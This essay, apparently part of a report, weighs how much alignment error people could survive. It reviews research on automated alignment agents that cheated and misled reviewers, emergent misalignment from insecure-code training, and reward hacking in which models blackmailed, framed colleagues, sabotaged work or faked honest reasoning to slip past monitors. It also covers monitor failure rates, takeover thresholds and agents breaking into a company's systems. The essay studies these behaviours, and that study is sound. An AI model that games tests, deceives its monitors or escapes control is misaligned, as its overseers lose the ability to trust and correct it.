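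The part that must be nearly right is therefore probably small compared with the whole of human values. It includes accepting correction, not manipulating the people who give it, and building successors that do the same. An AI could have odd ideas about beauty, justice or even honesty and still keep these dispositions. It also doesn't have to apply them exactly as a human would in every imaginable case, as long as they hold whenever it could escape control.

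Obedience is a more forgiving target than shared values in the sense that it lets an AI be wrong about more things, but the evidence doesn't establish that developers are more likely to achieve it in a superintelligence. "Accept correction" is short to describe, but that doesn't help developers tell a system that accepts correction from one that is waiting for a better opportunity to resist. The case for obedience is better for less capable systems, which have fewer ways to escape and whose mistakes people have more chance to notice.

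Obedience also leaves open whose corrections the AI should accept. An AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is still under human control, but most people would have lost control of their future.

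## Can errors be corrected in time?

An error in an AI does no lasting harm if people notice and fix it before it causes something they can't undo. How precisely developers must align a system therefore depends partly on how well they can correct it later.

Suppose that each day there is a chance c that developers notice a flaw and fix it, and a chance h that the flaw causes irreversible harm. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that the harm comes before the repair is

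h / (h + c)

With c at 1% and h at 0.01%, this is about 1%. If the flaw is harder to spot and c is only 0.01%, it rises to 50%, even though the flaw is no more dangerous on any given day. A more capable AI could make both numbers worse, because it might hide its flaws better and be harder to stop.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that alignment must be perfect. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from the online material for their book, they answer no, but add that partial alignment is still likely to be catastrophic.

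They are replying to people who expect AI to advance in steps, with time to find and fix mistakes at each one. They agree that researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but argue that there will be many critical differences between the AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones so powerful that, if one goes wrong, nobody can stop it and try again. Developers therefore have to prepare for all the differences in advance. This is often called the problem of the first critical try.

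Yudkowsky and Soares guess that intelligence has thresholds, but they say their argument holds even if AI improves gradually. Slow progress would give researchers more time with weak AIs, but those AIs would still differ from the dangerous ones. A good record would not prove that an AI is safe either, since it could act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that stop applying once people can no longer overrule it.

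How worrying this is depends on how many mistakes people could survive. Suppose there are 100 critical differences, and developers have an independent 99% chance of handling each one correctly. The chance that they handle all 100 correctly is about 37%. But if people could survive as many as three mistakes, the chance of a good outcome would be about 98%. Machine learning systems often keep working despite mistakes in their code or data, which is some reason to hope that mistakes in alignment would be survivable too. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will get this tolerance by luck, because they grow these systems through training and don't understand what is inside them.

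### What gradual progress offers

One reply is that the point of no return depends on an AI's circumstances as well as its abilities. An AI that would be unstoppable with control of a data centre might be safe to study without that control, so developers could test each system before giving it more freedom, as Carlsmith suggests. But a system's behaviour when it has no chance of escaping may reveal little about what it would do if it had a good chance.

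Developers may also get warning signs. An AI with poor judgement might try to escape when it is likely to fail, and people would learn a great deal from the failed attempt. People sometimes act on such signs. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But careless AIs are the most likely to give warnings, because a more careful AI would wait until it was likely to succeed.

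A third reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the wrong systems. The first AI that nobody can stop will probably have a predecessor that is almost as capable, and evidence about the predecessor should mostly carry over. This seems right for abilities and habits that change smoothly, but it is less reassuring about decisions. In the earlier table of takeover conditions, one AI attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 73%. A small gain in ability that raised its chance from 72% to 74% could therefore lead it to attempt a takeover after behaving well until then.

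The remaining reply is that AI can speed up alignment research, so that people find errors faster as systems become more dangerous. Some direct evidence about this was available by 2026.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, they picked several public benchmarks that measure it and a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

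Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method in a short paper. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents then tried again.

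The rules were meant to make cheating difficult. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the target model's general ability. They also combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them, and kept one benchmark secret from the agents as a check.

The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The leading methods also beat the original model on every secret benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Agents that optimised for a single benchmark did not find a fix that generalised, which fits the earlier point that a narrow proxy becomes unreliable under optimisation pressure.

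Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On the seven failures the humans worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the six human methods closed 20% on average, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

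#### Could a weaker AI align a stronger one?

The experiment most relevant to the first critical try used Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scored 158. If a five-point gain doubles the length of task a model can do, as in the comparison cited earlier, a two-point gain makes it about a third longer. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agent was also optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score, whereas in the main experiments that audit was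 an independent test.

An earlier experiment shows that such gains may not carry over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents tried to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%. But the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

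Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers already know how to measure. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect progress to slow when a failure appears only after days of work, because an agent can try hundreds of half-hour experiments but few that take a week. And an agent has nothing to optimise if a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it.

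The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They found the cheating partly because the agents described it in their reasoning, which a future model might not do.

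This work supports the hope that AI can speed up correction when people know what they are looking for. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do the same for flaws that a model hides during tests.

### Errors that look like successes

Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use this example to explain why alignment research might not recover in the same way. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without disaster, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

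Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study and align the next. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the research.

Part of the difficulty is that the work includes judgements that people make unreliably and can't easily check, such as how well a test of honesty predicts behaviour in a situation nobody can safely create. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a file a name from which the model can work out that it is being tested.

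Evidence can also mislead when each study is sound. Suppose researchers begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that a new AI has hidden goals. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the AI has no hidden goals. If the studies are independent, the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, they may together provide no more evidence than one study, in which case the chance is still 33%. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can check for independence.

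Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem, so their success doesn't show how to solve it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on easier tasks and learning to predict when the skill will transfer, or splitting hard judgements into parts that people can check. They consider both approaches unsolved. Small steps between systems help only if people can judge each step correctly, because a long series of small steps can still go in the wrong direction.

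### How reliable would an AI have to be?

Suppose an AI has the same chance p of causing an irreversible failure every day, independently of every other day. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

(1 − p)^3652.5

For this to be 50%, p must be about 0.019%, or one in 5,300. Better odds or longer periods require much lower daily risks:

| Chance of no irreversible failure | Daily risk allowed over 10 years | Daily risk allowed over 100 years |
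|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |

Correction makes these standards easier to meet. If people stop 99 of every 100 dangerous failures in time, the AI can begin one about every 53 days and still have a 50% chance of getting through the decade without one that goes unstopped. Failures that frequent would be alarming, but this standard is still very far from perfection.

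#### Failures with a common cause

Safeguards help less when failures have a common cause. For example, an AI and its monitor might each fail one day in 1,000, with disaster only if both fail on the same day. If they fail independently, the chance of disaster over ten years is about 0.4%. If a shared flaw makes the monitor fail on 5% of the days when the AI fails, the chance rises to about 17%. If they always fail together, it is 97%. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches could therefore add much less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

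If any of 1,000 independent copies of a model could cause a disaster alone, each would need a daily risk below one in 5.3 million to give people even odds of avoiding disaster over ten years. If all the copies always failed on the same days, a daily risk of one in 5,300 would be enough. Shared flaws can therefore make failures less frequent but also worse, because no sound copies are left to detect the problem or take over the work. Testing copies one at a time might also miss dangers that arise when they work together. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

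#### Risk that changes over time

The daily risk is also unlikely to stay constant as capability changes. If it starts at one in 5,300 and doubles each year, the chance of avoiding an irreversible failure is about 93% over the first year, 35% over the first four years, and almost zero over ten. If the risk instead halves each year, the chance over ten years is about 87% and hardly falls after that.

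Over long periods, whether risk rises or falls can matter more than where it starts. People can accept a noticeable risk at first if correction reliably reduces it, but even an initial risk that looks very small is not very reassuring if each new system is more dangerous than the last.

Assuming a constant daily risk is also misleading if the flaw is already present but causes failure only when an opportunity arises. A thousand days without a failure may then show only that no such opportunity has arisen.

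### When AI helps to build its successor

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI development. *AI is now building AI*, by Raj, reports Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

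Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and they depend on its own models' judgements. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, then used Claude models to study how the work was done and rate how automated it was. A model that overrated its own contribution could inflate the index. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't show how important that work is or how much it speeds up progress. In an earlier review, METR found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

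Anthropic also released figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a human. The monitor may stop harmless actions and miss harmful ones, so the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many were misaligned. But the figures show how much correction already depends on AI. At a billion decisions a month, keeping the daily risk of an irreversible failure to one in 5,300 would allow only one such failure in about 170 billion decisions.

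Anthropic does not claim to know how this will turn out. Aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or today's rare cases of misalignment might compound, becoming more common and less understood as models build their successors.

#### Compounding and correction

Whether errors compound depends on how much each generation magnifies the errors it inherits and what fraction review then removes. Suppose each generation makes an inherited error 1.5 times as large. If review then removes 40% of it, the error shrinks by a tenth per generation and falls to about 12% of its original size after 20 generations. If review removes only 30%, the error grows by 5% per generation and is more than 2.6 times its original size after 20 generations. If reviewers can't see the error at all, it grows to about 58 times its original size after ten generations.

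Errors could grow when an AI's judgements become the standard for its successor. If an agent designs a flawed test of honesty, for example, later agents that optimise for the test will build the flaw into everything they produce. Bowkis and colleagues expect this danger to increase once agents design their own measures of success. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a request, can also reinforce the model's existing misaligned tendencies, according to a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that Chen and colleagues cite.

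Correction is more likely when the standard comes from outside the chain of models. People might write new tests for each generation, keep some of them secret, and compare each system with several predecessors instead of only the latest. They might also use monitors with different training and keep older systems available in case they need to return to one. Chen and colleagues used some of these protections in their experiment, hiding a benchmark and forbidding agents to copy their own behaviour into the target model.

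Unlike the basin of attraction described in the previous section, external checks could work even on a model that was not disposed to improve, as long as it couldn't defeat them. But they take human time, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If developers respond by giving more of the checking to the models under review, they will more quickly remove the errors those models can detect, but may let the others through.

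## What do present AI systems show about error tolerance?

Every AI system in use today is imperfectly aligned, and none has caused a catastrophe. This may be because alignment tolerates large errors, or because these systems are still too weak for their errors to matter much.

In most experiments on current models, researchers introduce a known flaw into a model's training and measure how badly the model behaves. The results are evidence about d, the distance between an AI's goals and human ones, but they reveal little about the error tolerance t, the largest distance people could survive. They still bear on the danger, because a small tolerance is much more worrying if minor mistakes in training produce large errors in a model's goals.

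### Knowing and caring

In one of Yudkowsky's early parables, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a genie to move her further from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building instead of carrying her to safety. The wish had far more unstated conditions than anyone could have listed.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 was evidence that one part of alignment, specifying human values, is easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had suggested. Specifying values here means producing a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He says GPT-4 came close because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and usually get a sensible answer. He accepts that Yudkowsky and the others always expected a superintelligence to understand human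 values, but an AI that understood them and lied about them could not serve as such a function.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and MIRI replies that getting an AI to care was always the hard part. Yudkowsky says the complexity of human values matters because something that complicated has to end up in the AI's preferences, and that putting it there is much harder than getting the AI to predict what people would approve of.

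A defender of Barnett can answer that the instruction no longer has to be complicated, since developers could tell an AI to do whatever a language model calls good. Critics point out that developers could always have told an AI to phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thought that would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a language model built into an AI, unlike a person on the phone, could keep up with all of the AI's reasoning.

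But a short instruction helps only if training makes the AI follow it. Suppose a better model of the world shortens the description of the intended goal from 1,000 bits to 50, and that of some unintended goal from 990 to 40. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, as in the simplicity prior discussed earlier, the unintended goal is still about 1,000 times as likely as the intended one.

The two sides also disagree about how accurate the function must be. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, since the parable was about things any ordinary person would have wanted the genie to understand. That seems right for an AI that carries out everyday requests, but much more doubtful for one that searches for the highest-scoring future, because extremal Goodhart then becomes a danger.

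A year later, Barnett reviewed his post and put more weight on behaviour. In the old thought experiments, an AI pursued a slightly wrong goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. This is better evidence than good answers to ethical questions, because it concerns what models do. It suggests that d is fairly small in the situations people have tried. Someone who stresses the difference between knowing and caring will reply that an AI with quite different goals would also be helpful as long as helpfulness served those goals.

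### How a narrow flaw can spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further, on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and extends it.

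In the 2025 study, Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models behaved well on the standard test questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the wider misbehavior. The researchers suggested that the original examples made sense only if the assistant had bad intentions, and that the models had learned to be that kind of assistant.

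A pessimist would say that one bad dataset changed a model's whole character, so developers who overlook a small flaw may end up with a large one. An optimist would say that the flaw wasn't small, because every example in the dataset showed an assistant betraying its user. In the optimist's view, the models generalised much as a person might, which makes their errors easier to anticipate.

Some evidence supports the optimist's view that the spread is predictable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares test questions with the training examples by looking at the activity each produces inside the original model, and reports that in all twelve settings tested, misalignment was weaker on questions further from the training examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the damage was uneven and that the model's internal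 activity before the narrow training could help predict where it would appear. They also tried to reduce the damage by varying the learning schedule on one dataset, but didn't find a convincing case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

#### Flaws that standard tests miss

Real training data is mostly good, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the resulting models on standard questions, then repeated them with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

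| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment of this kind remained when only 5% of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

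Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when given the coding instruction, though the original model's rate was zero. This is moderately encouraging for correcting errors after they arise. But developers who relied on the standard questions would have thought that all these methods had removed the problem.

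Most recently, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) reported that reward models, which developers use to train other models, can also develop emergent misalignment without losing much general capability. A flaw in a reward model could spread to every model trained with it, and an ordinary test of the reward model's ability might not reveal it.

### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

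Betley and colleagues trained their models on bad examples on purpose, but training can also reward bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on training tasks can also lead to emergent misalignment. They made sure a model knew some ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the resulting misalignment as strong and present in all of Anthropic's tests. The model pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work.

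Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting, the most reliable of the three in Anthropic's tests, means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on this task. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer implies that it is the kind of assistant that defies its developers. Dubiński and colleagues note that safety training given after a model had learned to cheat could leave it still misbehaving in some contexts.

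#### Three attempts to reproduce the result

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because they have neither its training tasks nor access to Claude's internals. Three teams have tried to reproduce the effect with open models, and their results differ a good deal.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the misalignment that comes from learning to cheat and the remedy for it. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. The model learned to cheat nearly every time and became more misaligned as it did so. In the alignment tests, for instance, it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. When the training prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour, the model still learned to cheat but scored about as well on alignment as models that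 had never learned to cheat.

The researchers then tried to inoculate the model before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view, since its answers praised reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been inoculated, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Part of the difference came from the documents, which had raised misalignment on one test before the cheating began. Still, the model's answers about reward hacking were a poor guide to how later training would change it.

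*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment. In one of the worst cases, a small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in no more than 5.5% of trials on any other test. The researchers could not tell whether inoculation prompting helped, because misalignment was too rare and the measurements too uncertain. They also found that penalising KL divergence, the safeguard discussed earlier, produced models that cheated while reasoning as though they were solving the problem honestly, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

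Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment after training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied tasks that required many different ways of cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and sometimes replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about as well on Anthropic's six misalignment tests as they had before the training. The researchers also tried to increase misalignment by telling GPT-OSS that cheating was evil while still rewarding it, but this had almost no effect.

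Both models become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on insecure code, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that learning many unrelated tricks may give a model a set of tools without changing its character. The earlier studies may also have encouraged their models to treat reward hacking as a single bad trait by telling them about it in documents or prompts. The researchers also can't rule out that the training was too short or badly tuned.

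Pessimists can point out that the strongest misalignment appeared in the experiment closest to real commercial training, though optimists can reply that changing the prompt in that experiment prevented most of it. The variation between studies is a problem for both sides. Similar training flaws caused anything from almost no wider damage to a great deal, and nobody yet knows which features of training make the difference, so developers can't yet use the size of a flaw to infer how far a model's goals have moved.

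#### Does inoculation remove the flaw?

Inoculation prompting may also leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that included 90 individually innocuous answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those examples. With an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing, most of the models almost never gave that name under normal conditions. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers used the inoculation prompt again in testing. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character also triggered the persona in a substantial share of cases.

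The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, a GPT-4.1 model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. Including the reasoning behind the answers also helped. Anthropic's method has both features, so it may leave less hidden misalignment than most of these experiments did, but probably still some.

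### Misbehaviour outside these experiments

Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from systems that nobody had tried to make misaligned. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. If so, the attack was close to reward hacking, but the victim was a real company. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation during internal tests.

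A pessimist could reasonably say that the agents committed a serious crime to achieve a fairly ordinary aim, doing well on a test. An optimist could reasonably say that people discovered the attack, contained the agents and held back a later model that seemed unsafe, which is how correction is supposed to work. The incident shows that an error in motivation can cause real harm at present levels of capability, and that this particular harm was survivable.

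By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, rates the risk from misalignment as low. This rating can't settle how much error alignment can tolerate, since the risk could be low because of good motives, limited abilities or strong safeguards. Only good motives would still be reassuring if the model's successors were much more capable and harder to contain.

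### Tolerance or limited capability?

Carlsmith thinks that anyone who treats AI systems' bad behaviour as evidence about alignment should treat their good behaviour as evidence too. He complains that people worried about alignment often don't. They count an incident such as the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't count the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. They likewise learn from models that behave badly in unfamiliar situations but not from the many that behave well.

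By the rules of probability, anyone who counts a serious incident as evidence that alignment is hard must also count a year without one as at least some evidence that it is easy. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is hard or easy, and expects a serious incident in a given year with probability 60% if it is hard and 20% if it is easy. An incident should raise their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 75%, and a year without one should lower it to 33%.

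A year with few serious incidents is good evidence about today's models, but the absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence, because a model that can't overthrow human control won't do so whatever its motives. If a badly misaligned present system had only a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, a year without one would be 99.9% likely even if alignment tolerated almost no error. It would be close to certain if alignment tolerated a lot, so such a year should barely change anyone's beliefs about error tolerance.

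The enormous number of conversations people have had with AI doesn't overcome this difficulty, because in most of them the model had no opportunity to do anything irreversible. If a model had a billion independent opportunities to cause a disaster and never did, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it causes one in fewer than about three of every billion opportunities. But if only ten of a billion conversations gave it an opportunity, the same record would be compatible with a model that causes a disaster in 26% of its opportunities.

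Carlsmith says that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for recognisable reasons, such as completing a task, being helpful or playing a role, though some may have acquired a drive for power or survival. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue some strange long-term goal. This counts against the theory that training gives models alien ambitions, although a model hiding such ambitions would behave the same way. He grants that it is too early to relax, but he thinks AIs of intermediate ability might be safe enough to help with alignment research if they follow instructions about as reliably as current models do.

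#### An observation that would separate the two readings

To distinguish error tolerance from a lack of capability, researchers would have to keep the flaw the same while making the model more capable. They could include the same flawed examples in the training data of several models of increasing capability, check that the resulting errors were similar, and give each model realistic opportunities to escape or take resources. If alignment tolerates errors of that size, the more capable models should still decline the most dangerous opportunities. If present models are safe mainly because they are weak, attempts should become more common and more serious as success becomes more likely.

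Suppose a model tries to escape in 1% of trials when it is unlikely to succeed, and still in only 1% when success is almost certain. Something other than the risk of failure must be keeping the rate low. If the rate instead rises from 1% to 60%, the model's good behaviour depended on escape being unlikely to succeed.

There are too few results on model size to show a pattern. When Golechha and colleagues gave models hints about how to cheat, the Olmo model with 32 billion parameters had an average misalignment rate of 6.4%, compared with about 4% for the version with 7 billion. But learning to cheat made the largest model they tested, GPT-OSS-120b, hardly any more misaligned. None of these models had much power to misuse, and the tests did not vary how likely a harmful attempt was to succeed.

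A convincing experiment would also have to account for models that behave well because they recognise a simulation. It would need to cover many contexts, since a harmless formatting instruction revealed misalignment that the standard questions had missed, and to measure what models do rather than what they say they believe. Even then, a good result would apply only up to the highest capability tested, and researchers can't safely give a model a real chance to take over the world to see whether it would decline.

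## Who gives which pair of answers, and what do they recommend?

Few prominent people fit neatly into one of the four cells of the table near the start of the report. Some answer only one of the two questions, and the heads of the leading AI companies give answers to the precision question that fit neither column.

### Where people stand

On the scaling question, Yudkowsky and Soares say in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that they have no confident view on whether AI will plateau before superintelligence, and that their argument doesn't depend on it. A plateau might not help much, since the AIs that cause the catastrophe in their book's story are not far beyond human ability. They think a mostly aligned AI built with present methods would probably still be catastrophic, which puts them on the left on the precision question. They want governments to halt the development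 of superintelligence everywhere.

Mowshowitz fits the upper left cell better. He gives AI a nearly even chance of fully automating AI research in 2027, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he says the only acceptable plan he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the broad reading of the claim that scaling is enough. In a January 2026 essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities and said AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. His answer to the precision question is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a swarm more capable than the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but with a similar level of misalignment, could have done catastrophic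 damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He is claiming that error tolerance falls as capability rises. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he says that people can make the risk very small, though never zero, and that AI can be built safely. So he seems to think that today's errors would be too large in a more powerful system, but that developers can reduce them in time.

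OpenAI's leaders also expect very capable AI soon. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thinks the basic difficulty is generalisation. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI may fail to carry the values it learned in training over to new situations.

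In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they wrote that people might be unable to control an AI they could not begin to understand, even if it were perfectly aligned. If they are right, no degree of precision in alignment can guarantee human control, a possibility that neither column of the table covers.

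Carlsmith thinks alignment can tolerate some error, at least for AIs of intermediate ability, because they can follow instructions safely even if their motives are alien. His argument doesn't require an answer to the scaling question. He now works at Anthropic, but he repeated in a December 2025 talk that he speaks only for himself, so his optimism should not be taken as the company's position.

Christiano probably comes closest to the upper right cell, since he has argued that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction and reportedly thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year. But he also thinks a takeover would have an even chance of killing billions of people, so he is optimistic only about correcting errors before one happens.

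LeCun and Marcus belong in the lower row because they doubt present methods. Those doubts don't place them in either column, because someone can think language models are a dead end and still believe that a better design would need very precise alignment. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, shows how the two views can combine. He expects the main danger to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like a brain and is ruthless by default. Strictly speaking, he is predicting a large error in its goals, which is compatible with a generous tolerance for small errors.

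| | Is scaling enough? | How much error could people survive? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No confident view | Very little, with present methods | Halt development |
| Mowshowitz | Quite possibly, and soon | Little | Don't build superintelligence |
| Amodei | Yes, on the broad reading | Less than today's error, once AI is more capable | Slow down and use the time |
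| OpenAI | Expects self-improving AI within years | Even perfect alignment may not preserve control | Require safeguards at each threshold and limit superintelligence |
| Carlsmith | His argument needs no answer | A good deal, in obedient AIs of intermediate ability | Use those AIs to help make the next ones safe |

### Slowing down and adding safeguards

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't propose to stop training models. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants to use the extra time for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of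 what happens inside AI models).

In November he added an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic also took some steps on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is mainly useful as a precedent, because two weeks is very little time to find a flaw that a model hides during tests.

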